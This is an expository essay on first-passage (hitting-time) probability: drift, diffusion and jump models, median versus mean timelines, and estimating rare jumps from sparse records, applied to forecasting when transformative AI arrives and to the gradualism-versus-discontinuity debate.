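# Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed: hitting times, rare jumps and the arrival of transformative AI

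## What it means to forecast when a threshold is crossed

A forecast of when something will first happen combines a model of how the relevant part of the world changes with a test for whether it has happened yet. Probability theorists call the time when the test is first met a hitting time, or first-passage time. Louis Bachelier used the idea in 1900 in his theory of financial speculation, and Filip Lundberg used it in 1903 to calculate the chance that an insurer runs out of money. Physicists soon afterwards applied it to the random motion of small particles. Medical statisticians now model survival in much the same way, as the time until a patient's declining health first reaches a fatal level.

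Forecasts of transformative AI also have this form. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, though forecasters differ over the exact definition. Many of them instead forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the breadth of human intellectual ability. In both cases, the forecaster has some picture of how AI progresses, often unstated, and a threshold that progress has to cross.

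### State, predicate and hitting time

The state, written X_t, is everything in the model that evolves over time. It can be a single number, such as a capability score, or a list that also includes research effort and computing power. The predicate is a yes-or-no test applied to the state, such as "has the score reached 100?" or "is there transformative AI yet?" The hitting time T is the first moment at which the answer is yes:

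T = inf{t ≥ 0 : the predicate holds at time t}

Here "inf" (infimum) means the earliest such moment, and by convention T = ∞ if the threshold is never crossed. Only the first crossing counts, so a score that passes the threshold in year 8, falls below it in year 9 and passes it again in year 12 has T = 8.

Models of this kind also need a clock. It usually counts calendar years, but an engineer predicting when a car part will fail may prefer to count miles driven, and a forecaster of AI could count the total computing power used so far. To turn the result into a date, the AI forecaster must also predict when people will have used that much computing power.

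An average rate of progress doesn't determine when a threshold will be crossed, because many different patterns of movement share the same average. Suppose that a capability score is 10 units below its threshold and rises by an average of 1 unit a year. Dividing the distance by the rate gives ten years. But if the score rises each year by 2 units when a coin lands heads and by nothing when it lands tails, the average is still 1 unit a year, and the score reaches its threshold on the fifth head, which may come in year 5 or in year 15.

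To get a distribution over T from such a model, a forecaster simulates it. Toss a coin for each year in turn until the score reaches the threshold, write down the year, then start again from the beginning. After several thousand runs, the share of runs that ended in each year approximates the probability of that year. The coin-toss model is simple enough for exact arithmetic, which gives these figures:

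| Year | First crossing in this year | No crossing by the end of the year | Chance of crossing this year, given none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 7.8% | 89.1% | 8.1% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 77.3% | 13.2% |
| 8 | 13.7% | 63.7% | 17.7% |
| 9 | 13.7% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| 12 | 8.1% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| 15 | 3.1% | 5.9% | 34.0% |

Simulation adds errors, but they are mostly small. With 1,000 runs, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A program that checks the score only once a year can also miss a path that crosses the threshold in March and falls back by December, although this cannot happen in the coin-toss model, where the score never falls. More runs reduce the first error and shorter time steps reduce the second, but neither corrects wrong assumptions about how the score moves.

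The third column of the table is the survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), the probability that the score has not crossed by time t. The name comes from mortality studies, but here "survival" means that the event has not happened yet. The last column is a yearly version of the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of crossing now, given that the score has not crossed so far. In continuous time, if f(t) is the probability density of T, the hazard rate is h(t) = f(t)/S(t). Each function determines the other, since S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

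These hazards are right for an observer who can see only whether the crossing has happened. An observer who can also see the score can forecast more accurately. If the score has climbed 8 units after ten years without a crossing, it needs one more head, and the expected wait is two years. If it has climbed only 2 units, it needs four more heads, and the expected wait is eight years. In most applications of hitting times, though, nobody observes the state directly. Doctors infer a patient's health from blood tests and other markers, and researchers infer what AI systems can do from benchmarks, which measure it imperfectly.

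### Median, mean and "never"

People rarely state a whole distribution. When they say they have a two-year timeline, the listener has to guess which feature of the distribution the two years describe. Koby Lewis discusses this ambiguity in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Lewis thinks most people have in mind the median, the date by which arrival becomes more likely than not, because forecasters who specify their measure tend to use it. The post's examples are the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI, and ESPAI, a survey of AI experts. A natural first guess for the listener, however, is the mean, the probability-weighted average of the possible dates. One commenter on the post thinks instead of the mode, the single most likely date, and remarked that this tends to make timelines look shorter.

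In the coin-toss model, years 8 and 9 tie for the mode, the median is year 9 and the mean is year 10. The gaps are small because the distribution is compact, and they widen when a model has a long tail of late dates. Two people who agree on every probability could then give dates many years apart by quoting different measures. Changes in a forecast can also be misreported. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that The Guardian and other outlets made substantial errors in reporting how the timelines of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* had moved.

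The mean has a further defect, which is the main point of Lewis's post. A forecaster may think it possible that AGI never arrives, perhaps because some other catastrophe comes first or because governments enforce an indefinite ban. Any such probability, however small, makes the mean useless. The mean of a hitting time equals the area under its survival function:

E[T] = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt

Suppose each path of the coin-toss model has a 10% chance, fixed at the outset, of stalling for good before the threshold. The survival function then never falls below 0.1, so the area under it grows without limit. The first hundred years add at least 10 to the area, and the first thousand add at least 100. With a 1% chance of stalling, the area still grows without limit, but more slowly. We can either set T to infinity on the stalled paths, which makes the mean infinite, or leave T without a value there, which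 makes the mean undefined. Lewis mentions both treatments, but neither gives a usable number.

The median is less affected. The 10% chance of stalling moves it from year 9 to year 10, by which time 56% of paths have crossed. Higher percentiles are more sensitive. The share of paths that have crossed approaches 90% without reaching it, so there is no date by which crossing is 90% likely. If the chance of never crossing rises above one half, there is no median date either.

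Another option is the conditional mean, the average over only those paths that cross. In this example it stays at ten years whether the chance of stalling is 10% or 60%. That stability is useful, but a forecaster who quotes only ten years when the chance of stalling is 60% leaves out the most likely outcome, which is that the threshold is never crossed. Lewis suggests stating the probability of "never" next to the timeline wherever it is large enough to matter.

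A chance of "never" can also make a crossing in the next year less likely the longer we have waited. In the coin-toss model where every path can cross, the yearly hazard rises from 25% in year 10 to 34% in year 15, because most of the paths still running have already collected several heads. If some paths stall and never cross, the hazard falls from 20% to 15% over the same years, because most of the paths that can cross have already done so. By the end of year 15, about 65% of the remaining paths are stalled.

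### Drift, diffusion and jumps

The coin toss was an arbitrary choice of movement. More generally, mathematicians divide random movement into three parts. The first is drift, the steady, predictable part, which alone would raise the example score by exactly 1 unit every year. The second is diffusion, a continuous random fluctuation usually modelled as Brownian motion. With drift and diffusion together, the score wobbles above and below a rising line but never jumps.

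Jumps are sudden changes that happen at random dates and often have random sizes. A score that moves only by jumps may stay the same for years and then gain 10 units overnight. If this happens once a decade on average, the score rises by an average of 1 unit a year, but it doesn't change in most years and rises by 10 units or more in the rest. The intensity of the jumps is the expected number per unit of time. A point process is a random process whose outcomes are dated events, such as jumps. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which the chance of a jump in the next month is always the same, whatever has happened before.

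### A dispute about AI restated as a dispute about hitting times

In 2021 a group of AI researchers held a long written discussion titled *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, dates it from 23 September to 2 October. The discussion followed a debate between Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance through many modest improvements, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who thought a few insights might advance it a long way at once. The participants argued over the Wright brothers, nuclear weapons and steam engines, and often disagreed about what such cases could prove. In a comment under the transcript, David A. Dalrymple, posting as davidad, proposed a formal account of their disagreement.

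He began by supposing that each person's detailed picture of the world can be written as a stochastic differential equation driven by a Lévy process. The equation describes how the state changes under a random input, the Lévy process. The input's changes over separate periods are independent, and its changes over periods of equal length have the same distribution. Every such process splits into drift, diffusion and jumps, by the Lévy–Khintchine formula. Because the effect of the input can depend on the current state, the equation covers exponential growth as well as Brownian and Poisson models.

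Dalrymple claims that this set-up covers more or less any continuous-time model in which the past affects the future only through the present and the choice of starting date makes no difference. These conditions are less restrictive than they sound. If rising investment speeds up AI progress, for example, the modeller can include investment in the state, and the rules for how the state changes can then stay fixed while the pace of progress varies.

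The predicate is the yes-or-no question of whether the threshold has been crossed. Its answer changes from no to yes at a single moment, even if the score has been rising by only a hundredth of a unit a day. Dalrymple remarked that the whole point of defining transformative AI is, in a sense, to put a discontinuity into everyone's model. Forecasters can agree that some event will count as the crossing and still disagree entirely about how the score will move before it.

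According to Dalrymple, the gradualist and rare-jump views disagree about which terms of the model a forecaster can ignore. The jumps are negligible on the gradualist view, while the diffusion is negligible on the rare-jump view, which he called "catastrophist". A term is negligible in his sense if setting it to zero in the correct model hardly changes the hitting times. A term can therefore be negligible for forecasting the date of crossing even if it greatly affects other features of the path.

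Whether a change in the forecast is small enough to ignore depends on how the forecast will be used. Suppose the example score drifts up by a steady 0.9 units a year and has a 1% chance each year of jumping 10 units, so that it still rises by 1 unit a year on average. Without the jumps, the score is certain to cross after 11.1 years. With them, about one path in ten crosses earlier, but the median is still 11.1 years. Somebody who only wants the median can therefore drop the jumps, but somebody who has to prepare for a crossing within five years needs them, because dropping them reduces its probability from about 5% to zero. Dalrymple set no tolerance for the test, so two people could use the same model and disagree about whether its jumps can be dropped.

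He also named a third possibility, that neither term is negligible, and suspected that Yudkowsky actually held this view. Someone who holds it can, without contradiction, extrapolate ordinary trends in most fields, expect trends to break upwards now and then, and put little trust in extrapolation about AGI.

The restatement explains why each side in the debate seemed to accuse the other of overestimating rare events. According to Dalrymple, one side thought the other gave too much weight to leaps over large barriers, while the other thought its opponents gave too much weight to the accumulation of small moves. These accusations don't determine which side expects AI sooner, because either kind of movement can give early or late dates, depending on how often the leaps occur or how fast the small moves add up.

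Dalrymple also wrote in the comment that diffusions are "all kind of alike". Covariances characterise them, as with bell curves, and past data support good bets about them. He used this to explain why gradualists treat the record of unrelated technologies as evidence about AGI. Jump processes differ greatly from one another, and he held that they are hard to forecast from historical data, especially when the intensity is low and the jumps are large. He asserted this without deriving it. The difficulty he described lies in estimating how often the jumps come and how large they are. Anyone who already knew both could simulate the paths and count the crossing dates, exactly as for the coin toss.

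## How steady growth, noise and jumps shape the crossing date

For simple models of how a score moves, an exact formula gives the distribution of the crossing date without simulation. In the running example, the score starts 10 units below its threshold and rises by 1 unit a year on average. If we keep that average and change only the kind of movement, any difference between the forecasts comes from that change.

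### The Lévy–Khintchine formula

The split into drift, diffusion and jumps comes from a theorem about Lévy processes. If X_t, the change in the score after t years, is a Lévy process, then its changes over separate periods are independent, changes over equal periods have the same distribution, and the chance of a noticeable change shrinks to zero as the period gets shorter. We can therefore cut ten years into ten yearly changes or 3,650 daily ones, and either way X_10 is a sum of independent pieces with the same distribution. Not every probability distribution can be split this way into any number of pieces. Schilling's *An Introduction to Lévy and Feller Processes* (2016) traces the search for those that can to Bruno de Finetti in 1929, and credits Kolmogorov, Lévy and Khintchine with identifying them exactly.

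They stated it through the characteristic function, which is the average of e^(iuX_t) for each real number u, where i is the square root of −1. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are identical, so the formula fixes the whole distribution of X_t:

E[e^(iuX_t)] = e^(tψ(u))

ψ(u) = ibu − ½σ²u² + ∫ (e^(iux) − 1 − iux·1{|x| ≤ 1}) ν(dx)

The term ibu is the drift. If it were the only term, the score would rise by exactly b units every year. The term −½σ²u² is the diffusion, and σ is its volatility. With diffusion alone, the change over t years follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ√t. When the state consists of several quantities, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

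The integral covers the jumps, and the Lévy measure ν gives the expected number of jumps per year in each range of sizes. The most familiar case is the compound Poisson process, in which jumps arrive at a rate λ and each has a random size with distribution F. Its Lévy measure is λF, as *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) derives. If λ is 0.5 per year and one jump in ten is larger than 5 units, ν assigns 0.05 to sizes above 5, which means one such jump every 20 years on average.

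The last piece of the integral, −iux·1{|x| ≤ 1}, applies only to jumps of size 1 or less. A Lévy process can make infinitely many small jumps in a year but only finitely many big ones, as *Notes on stochastic integration theory with respect to càdlàg semimartingales* (2025) explains. The small jumps may not have a finite sum, so the formula subtracts their average contribution and counts it under b. For example, a score that jumps by 1 unit once a year and stands still in between has b = 1. The cutoff at size 1 is a convention, and moving it changes b but not σ or ν. When the number of jumps is finite, as in every example below, we can leave the correction out, and b is then the slope between jumps.

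The formula also shows why small jumps are hard to tell from diffusion. Suppose that the score moves only by jumps of size h, which arrive at a rate of 1/h per year so that the average stays at 1 unit a year. Without the correction, its exponent is

ψ(u) = (e^(iuh) − 1)/h = iu − ½hu² − (i/6)h²u³ + …

For small h this is close to the exponent of a drift of 1 with a diffusion of variance h. Schilling reports a more general result, proved by de Finetti, that every distribution of this kind is a limit of sums of Poisson jumps. Even Brownian motion is such a limit, as jumps up and down become smaller and more frequent. So whether a step counts as a jump in a forecast depends on its size relative to the remaining gap. A technique that adds 0.01 units overnight is strictly a discontinuity, but it hardly affects when a score 10 units below the threshold will cross it.

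### How much the framework covers

A Lévy process on its own covers much less than Dalrymple claimed for his set-up. Its changes are independent, so a breakthrough last year has no effect on the chance of one this year. The distribution of those changes also stays the same over time, so the expected rise in 2030 is the same as in 1990. Few people would accept either condition for a field whose funding has grown enormously.

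The claim is more plausible for the stochastic differential equation he proposed, where the effect of the random input depends on the current state. *The Symbol Associated with the Solution of a Stochastic Differential Equation* (2009) considers such equations with bounded coefficients. Their solutions are Feller processes, which are Markov processes that satisfy some continuity conditions. Within this class, the Lévy processes are exactly those with "constant coefficients". *Solutions of Lévy-driven SDEs with unbounded coefficients as Feller processes* (2016) cites a loose converse, due to Courrège and von Waldenfels. Under a mild technical condition, every Feller process has a drift b(x), a covariance Q(x) and a jump measure ν(x, dy) at each point x. For a short time after reaching x, it moves much like the Lévy process with that drift, covariance and jump measure.

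Like rising investment, the number of breakthroughs so far can be part of the state, and the jump rate can then depend on it. In principle the state can contain the entire past, which makes any process Markovian. But a framework that fits every process rules nothing out, so a forecaster gets predictions from it only by keeping the state small.

Enlarging the state does not remove all of the model's limits. Neither the Lévy process nor the solution of the equation can jump on a date fixed in advance. If the score counts only publicly released systems and a company has announced its release dates, the model cannot reproduce the resulting jumps exactly, even if the state includes a calendar. Growth can also accelerate so fast that the score becomes infinite in finite time, and the equation then describes the score only until that happens.

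Letting the coefficients depend on the state also weakens Dalrymple's remark that diffusions are all kind of alike because covariances characterise them. One drift and one volatility completely describe a one-dimensional diffusion with constant coefficients. When the coefficients vary, the modeller has to specify both at every score, including scores nobody has observed yet, so two diffusions that behave identically up to today's score can differ beyond it. The examples below have constant coefficients, so their crossing dates follow simple formulas.

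### Drift and diffusion

Under drift alone, the score rises by 1 unit every year and crosses after exactly 10 years. Now add a Brownian motion with volatility 1, so that the score after t years has a mean of t and a standard deviation of √t. Lévy worked out the distribution of the first crossing for this case, and Coutin and Dorobantu (2009), in *First passage time law for some Lévy processes with compound Poisson*, give its density. For a gap of 10 and a drift of 1, it is

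f(t) = 10/√(2πt³) · exp(−(10 − t)²/(2t))

The crossing time follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean is 10 years, the same as without the noise, and its standard deviation is 3.2 years. The median is 9.5 years, and 90% of crossings fall between 5.7 and 15.9 years. The coin-toss model has the same mean and standard deviation, because its score also rises by 1 unit a year on average with a variance of 1.

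For a gap a, a drift m and a volatility σ, the mean crossing time is a/m and its variance is aσ²/m³, so the drift strongly affects both the mean and the spread. Halving the drift to 0.5 units a year doubles the mean to 20 years and raises the standard deviation to 8.9 years. A larger gap makes the spread smaller relative to the mean, because good and bad years have more time to offset each other. With a gap of 40 units and a drift of 1, the mean is 40 years and the standard deviation is only 6.3 years. These results assume that the forecaster knows the drift and the volatility.

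Without drift, the score still reaches the threshold eventually with probability 1, but the median wait is about 220 years. A quarter of paths have not crossed after 1,000 years, and 8% have not crossed after 10,000. The mean crossing time is infinite because the survival function falls roughly as 8/√t, too slowly for the area under it to be finite.

With a downward drift, the process may never cross the threshold. If volatility is 1 and the drift is −m, the probability of ever crossing a gap a is e^(−2ma), which is 37% for a gap of 10 and a drift of −0.05 units a year. A change in drift from slightly positive to slightly negative therefore makes a certain crossing improbable, and the change might be hard to notice in a few years of data.

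### Jumps of different sizes

Now suppose that the score stands still except when it jumps. Each jump adds h units, and jumps arrive at a rate of 1/h per year. If h divides 10, the score crosses at jump number n = 10/h. The wait for each jump has an exponential distribution with mean h years, and the waits are independent, so the crossing time is a sum of n such waits and has a Gamma distribution:

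f(t) = t^(n−1) e^(−t/h) / (hⁿ (n − 1)!)

*The first-crossing area of a diffusion process with jumps* (2012) obtains the same result for unit jumps from the Laplace transform, the average of e^(−λT), where T is the crossing time. For jumps at rate θ and a gap of n, the transform equals (θ/(θ + λ))ⁿ, with one factor for each exponential wait.

The mean crossing time is n·h = 10 years for every such h, and the standard deviation is √(10h). The table compares three jump sizes against drift alone and drift plus diffusion, all with the same 10-year mean.

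| Movement of the score | Median (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Range of the middle 90% (years) | Chance of crossing within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 10 | 0 | exactly 10 | 0 |
| Drift with volatility 1 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 to 15.9 | about 1 in 80 million |
| Jumps of 1 unit, once a year on average | 9.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 to 15.7 | 0.005% |
| Jumps of 5 units, once in 5 years | 8.4 | 7.1 | 1.8 to 23.7 | 6% |
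| Jumps of 10 units, once in 10 years | 6.9 | 10 | 0.5 to 30 | 18% |

Larger jumps make both very early and very late crossings more likely. They also bring the median forward, from 9.7 years with jumps of 1 unit to 6.9 years with jumps of 10. Someone who expects rare large jumps could therefore have an earlier median than a gradualist who expects the same average rate of progress, yet assign a much higher probability to a wait of more than 20 years.

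The rows for volatility 1 and for unit jumps have the same mean and standard deviation, but their chances of a crossing within two years differ by a factor of about 3,600. Both chances are too small to matter here, but a discrepancy remains when the chances are larger. A diffusion with a drift of 1 and a variance of 10 units a year has a crossing time with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, the same as for jumps of 10 units. The chance of a crossing within two years is 6.4% for the diffusion and 18% for the jumps. So a forecaster who fits a diffusion to a score that jumps may get the average date and its spread right and still underestimate the chance of an early crossing by a factor of nearly three.

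When one jump of 10 units is enough, the crossing time is exponential, with survival function S(t) = e^(−t/10) and a constant hazard of 10% a year. This distribution is memoryless, so after ten years without a crossing, the expected remaining wait is still ten years and the median is still 6.9. With jumps of 5 units, someone who knows only that the score has not crossed after ten years should expect to wait another 6.7 years, and with jumps of 1 unit, another 2.7 years. A forecaster who believed in a single decisive jump at a constant rate would therefore be right to keep putting AI the same number of years away, though people sometimes ridicule such forecasts.

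### Overshoot

The gap in these examples was always a whole number of jumps. When it isn't, the number of jumps needed is the gap divided by the jump size, rounded up. For example, if the score starts at 0, the threshold is 10 and each jump adds 4 units, two jumps take the score to 8 and the third takes it to 12. The score then passes the threshold by 2 units, which is called the overshoot.

Overshoot lengthens the average wait. By Wald's identity, the average rate of progress times the mean crossing time equals the gap plus the mean overshoot. Suppose the gap is 10 units and the score rises by 1 unit a year on average. With jumps of 4 units once every four years, the mean crossing time is 12 years. With jumps of 20 units once every 20 years, it is 20 years, and the overshoot is 10 units. Dividing the gap by the rate therefore gives the correct mean only when the score lands exactly on the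 threshold.

Jump sizes are usually random, and the overshoot then depends on how quickly large jumps become improbable. If sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 units, a jump that clears the remaining gap overshoots by an amount with that same distribution, whether the gap was 1 unit or 10. *Intra-Horizon Expected Shortfall and Risk Structure in Models with Jumps* (2020) uses this property to split the risk of crossing a barrier by type of jump. When a jump of a given exponential type causes the crossing, the overshoot is independent of the crossing date, so late crossings overshoot no further on average than early ones.

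With heavier tails, the overshoot depends on the gap. Suppose a jump exceeds x units with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. The mean jump is again 2 units, but a jump that clears a gap of 2 units now overshoots by 2 on average, and one that clears a gap of 10 overshoots by 10. Under this model, a jump that crosses the threshold from far below would probably land far above it.

For transformative AI, the threshold is the minimum a system must be able to do, and the overshoot measures how much more it can do when it first qualifies. A jump with a large overshoot may also take the score past other thresholds on the same day. If a government sets a warning level 2 units below the threshold and jump sizes are exponentially distributed with mean 2, 37% of the jumps that cross the warning level also cross the threshold.

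### How much warning there is

A continuous path has to pass every level below the threshold before reaching it. An observer can therefore set alarms at scores of 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, which will go off at successive times that approach the crossing time but all come before it. Probabilists call a time predictable if a sequence of earlier times converges to it in this way. Under drift with volatility 1, the crossing is predictable in this sense for anyone who watches the score continuously, although at the outset they can place the date only to within several years.

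The jump times of a Poisson process are at the other extreme. No sequence of alarms can announce them, and a time with this property is called totally inaccessible. The definition concerns only the last moments before the event, so it applies equally to all the jump models. With unit jumps, an observer who sees the score at 9 knows the next jump will cross the threshold, but that jump still comes without notice, after an average wait of one year. With jumps of 10 units, the score gives no warning before it crosses.

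Suppose a government plans to start preparing when the score reaches the halfway mark, 5 units below the threshold, and needs a year to finish. The average time from halfway to the threshold is five years under drift with volatility 1, under jumps of 1 unit and under jumps of 5 units. The chance that it is less than one year is about 0.005% under drift with volatility 1, 0.4% under jumps of 1 unit and 18% under jumps of 5 units. With jumps of 10 units, the score reaches the halfway mark and the threshold at the same moment, so the plan always fails. Because the average is the same in the first three cases, knowing it would not help the government choose between this plan and a more cautious one.

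How much notice an observer gets also depends on what they can see. This problem arose in credit risk research, which has two kinds of model for when a company defaults on its debt. Structural models, which Jarrow and Protter trace to Black and Scholes in 1973 and Merton in 1974, derive default from the company's finances, typically as the moment when the value of its assets falls to a fixed level. If that value moves continuously, default is predictable. Reduced-form models, which date from the 1990s, leave out the finances and treat default as the jump of a Poisson-like process with a given intensity, which makes it totally inaccessible.

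Jarrow and Protter (2004), in *Structural Versus Reduced Form Models*, argue that the real difference between structural and reduced-form models is the information they assume. Structural models assume the modeller knows everything the company's managers know about its assets and debts, while reduced-form models assume the modeller knows only what the market knows. *From the decompositions of a stopping time to risk premium decompositions* (2009) notes more generally that a predictable time can become totally inaccessible for an observer with less information, so a company's default can surprise investors even if nothing about the company jumps.

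*Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* (Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues, 2004) works this out for a company whose cash balance follows a Brownian motion that its managers can observe. The company enters serious distress once the balance has stayed below zero for a set length of time, and it defaults if the deficit then doubles. The market sees only whether the balance is above or below zero and, once the set time has passed, whether the deficit has doubled. The managers can therefore watch default approach, while for the market default has an intensity, which is zero until the set time has passed and then equals 1/(2s), where s is the time since the balance was last zero.

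If the set time is shorter than a year, this intensity is 50% a year after one year below zero and 12.5% a year after four. It falls because a company that has survived that long has probably recovered somewhat. An earlier model by Duffie and Lando reached a similar result by assuming that investors see the value of the assets at intervals and with added noise.

Similarly, staff at an AI laboratory who test a system throughout its training might see a capability rise smoothly towards a threshold, while outsiders who see only the finished system experience a sudden arrival. Surprise among outsiders is therefore weak evidence that the capability jumped. But if it did jump, better access would not have removed the surprise. The staff might have known that a jump was likely or how large it would be, but not the day it would come.

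### Drift and jumps together

Suppose now that the score drifts up by 1 unit a year and also makes half a jump a year on average, with exponential sizes of mean 2. The jumps add another unit a year, so the average rate is now 2 units a year. For an observer who can see that the remaining gap is g, the hazard of a crossing by jump is the jump rate times the chance that a jump clears the gap:

hazard = λ · P(size > g) = 0.5 · e^(−g/2)

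The hazard of a jump clearing the gap is about 0.3% a year when the gap is 10 units, 4% at 5 units and 18% at 2 units. When the gap is almost zero, any jump will clear it, and the hazard approaches 50% a year. Drift shrinks the gap until ordinary jumps can clear it, and these are far more frequent than the exceptional jumps that could clear the whole gap from the start. The jump rate is constant in this model, though it could also rise with the score, for instance if AI speeds up AI research.

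The mean crossing time is 5.5 years. Half of the paths drift onto the threshold, and the other half jump over it, overshooting by 2 units on average. The crossing time as a whole is therefore neither predictable nor totally inaccessible. An observer can see a drifting path approach the threshold but gets no notice of the exact moment when a path will jump over it. A warning level 2 units below the threshold fails in about 18% of all paths, because the score passes both levels in a single jump.

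Neither the drift nor the jumps are negligible here by Dalrymple's test. Without the jumps, the score crosses after exactly 10 years. Without the drift, it takes 12 years on average, because it covers the gap of 10 plus a mean overshoot of 2 at an average of 1 unit a year. Both figures are far from the 5.5 years with drift and jumps together. This resembles Dalrymple's third possibility, although he compared jumps with diffusion rather than drift.

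With diffusion as well, all three components are present, and Coutin and Dorobantu's main theorem gives the density of the crossing time. Let λ be the jump rate, Y a jump's size, G_t the gap at time t and L the date of the last jump before t. Then

f(t) = λ·E[1{T > t}·P(Y > G_t)] + E[1{T > L}·f̃(t − L, G_L)]

The first expectation is the hazard of crossing by a jump, averaged over the possible gaps between the score and the threshold if the score has not yet crossed. The second covers paths that reach the threshold by continuous movement, where f̃ is the inverse Gaussian density for a score that starts from the gap left by the last jump and has moved continuously since.

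At the start, the second expectation is zero, because a continuous path needs time to travel 10 units. The density at time zero is therefore the jump rate times the chance that one jump clears the gap, or 0.3% a year in the example. Almost all the probability of a crossing in the next few weeks comes from jumps, even if jumps contribute little to the average rate of progress. Similarly, if a company's value moves continuously and is some way above the default level, a structural model implies almost no extra interest on a loan due next month. Lenders actually charge more, which is one reason credit modellers added jumps or limited the market's information in their models.

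Coutin and Dorobantu also state that the score will eventually cross the threshold with probability one if and only if the drift plus the average contribution of the jumps is zero or positive. For example, a score that loses 0.5 units a year between jumps but gains 1 unit a year on average from jumps will eventually cross, although someone watching it during a long interval without jumps would see only decline.

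When the threshold is far away, the hazard depends heavily on the distribution of jump sizes. Replacing the exponential sizes with the heavy-tailed ones, which exceed x with probability 1/x², leaves the rate at half a jump a year and the mean size at 2. But the hazard falls from 4% to 2% a year at a gap of 5 units, and rises from 0.3% to 0.5% at a gap of 10. At a gap of 20, it is 0.125% a year for the heavy-tailed sizes and 0.002% for the exponential ones, a ratio of 55. Only a jump of more than 20 units can close that gap, and one occurs about once in 800 years under the heavy-tailed distribution and once in 44,000 years under the exponential.

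## Why a historical record says little about rare, large jumps

The gap between a wait of 800 years and one of 44,000 came entirely from the distribution of jump sizes, which a forecaster would have to learn from past jumps. As Dalrymple held, history is a poor guide to rare, large jumps, mainly because it contains so few of them. From those few, a forecaster has to estimate how often jumps come, how large they are and whether their frequency or size is changing.

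### How often jumps come

Suppose jumps big enough to cross the threshold arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ. The probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls below 5% once λ exceeds about 3/n. When none has arrived in n years, statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. After 70 years without a jump (roughly the age of AI as a research field), the bound is 4.3% a year, or one jump every 23 years on average. The record gives no lower bound above zero, because a rate of zero would also have produced no jumps.

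Rates below the bound are hard to tell apart. If jumps come once in 70 years on average, a 70-year record with no jumps has probability e^(−1), or 37%. If they come once in 700 years, it has probability e^(−0.1), or 90%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 2.5, despite the tenfold difference between the rates. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 71%. Yet the chance of a jump in the next 20 years is 25% at the higher rate and 3% at the lower. It would take 233 years without a jump to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. Until then, the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior belief, which is why some AI forecasters put most of their effort into choosing it.

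People may also estimate a rate of zero from an empty record. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a hypothetical forecaster in 1864 who relies only on history and so expects no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years. Assassins then killed Lincoln in 1865, Garfield in 1881 and McKinley in 1901. The forecaster would have done better to use the upper bound. Seventy-five years without an assassination are compatible with a rate of 4% a year, which gives a 22% probability of three or more assassinations in 40 years.

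If k events occur in n years, the estimated rate is k/n per year, with a relative standard error of about 1/√k, or 50% for four events and 10% for 100. When k is small, exact confidence intervals are wide and lopsided. At the 95% level, one jump in 70 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 13 years to one in 2,800 years, and four jumps in 70 years are compatible with a rate from one in 7 years to one in 64 years.

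Even these intervals assume that the events are independent. The same comment notes that self-exciting models, in which one event temporarily raises the chance of another, describe terrorist activity well. If events cluster this way, four of them may be a single burst, which makes the long-run rate more uncertain than the formula implies.

### How large they are

To estimate the chance of a jump larger than any so far, a forecaster has to fit a distribution to the observed sizes and extend it. A common choice is a power law, in which the chance that a jump exceeds x is

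P(size > x) = (x/x_min)^(−a) for x ≥ x_min

The heavy-tailed sizes in the earlier examples followed this law with a = 2 and a minimum of 1. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, fits the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. Apart from terms that don't involve a, the log-likelihood of n sizes x_1, …, x_n is

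n ln a − a Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

It peaks at a = n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min). The width of the peak gives the standard error, which works out at a/√n.

Suppose a forecaster has seen 20 jumps and estimates the exponent as a = 2. The standard error is 0.45, so exponents from about 1.1 to 2.9 lie within two standard errors. If the estimate is right, one jump in 100 exceeds ten times the minimum size. At the lower end of the range, one in 13 does, and at the upper end, about one in 780, so the chance varies sixtyfold. The observed jumps do little to narrow this range, since probably none of them was that large. Even if one jump in 13 is that large, a record of 20 jumps will include none of them about 20% of the time.

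The uncertainty grows as we extrapolate to larger jumps. The same range of exponents changes the probability by a factor of 3.5 for jumps of twice the minimum size, and by a factor of nearly 4,000 for jumps of 100 times the minimum. Shrinking the sixtyfold range to twofold would take a record of about 700 jumps.

The estimates so far assume that jump sizes follow a power law. They could instead follow the upper half of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. With the same minimum and average logarithm as the power law, this distribution puts one jump in 4,200 above ten times the minimum, so the highest plausible chance of such a jump is now more than 300 times the lowest. Twenty jumps would hardly settle which distribution is correct, because on average they favour the correct one by a factor of only three or four.

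Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that the usual least-squares fits can give badly wrong exponents and no indication of whether the data follow a power law at all. Their procedure adds a goodness-of-fit test and then compares the power law with rival distributions by their likelihoods. It ruled out the power law for some of the quantities they examined, but such a test needs enough large observations to distinguish between the distributions.

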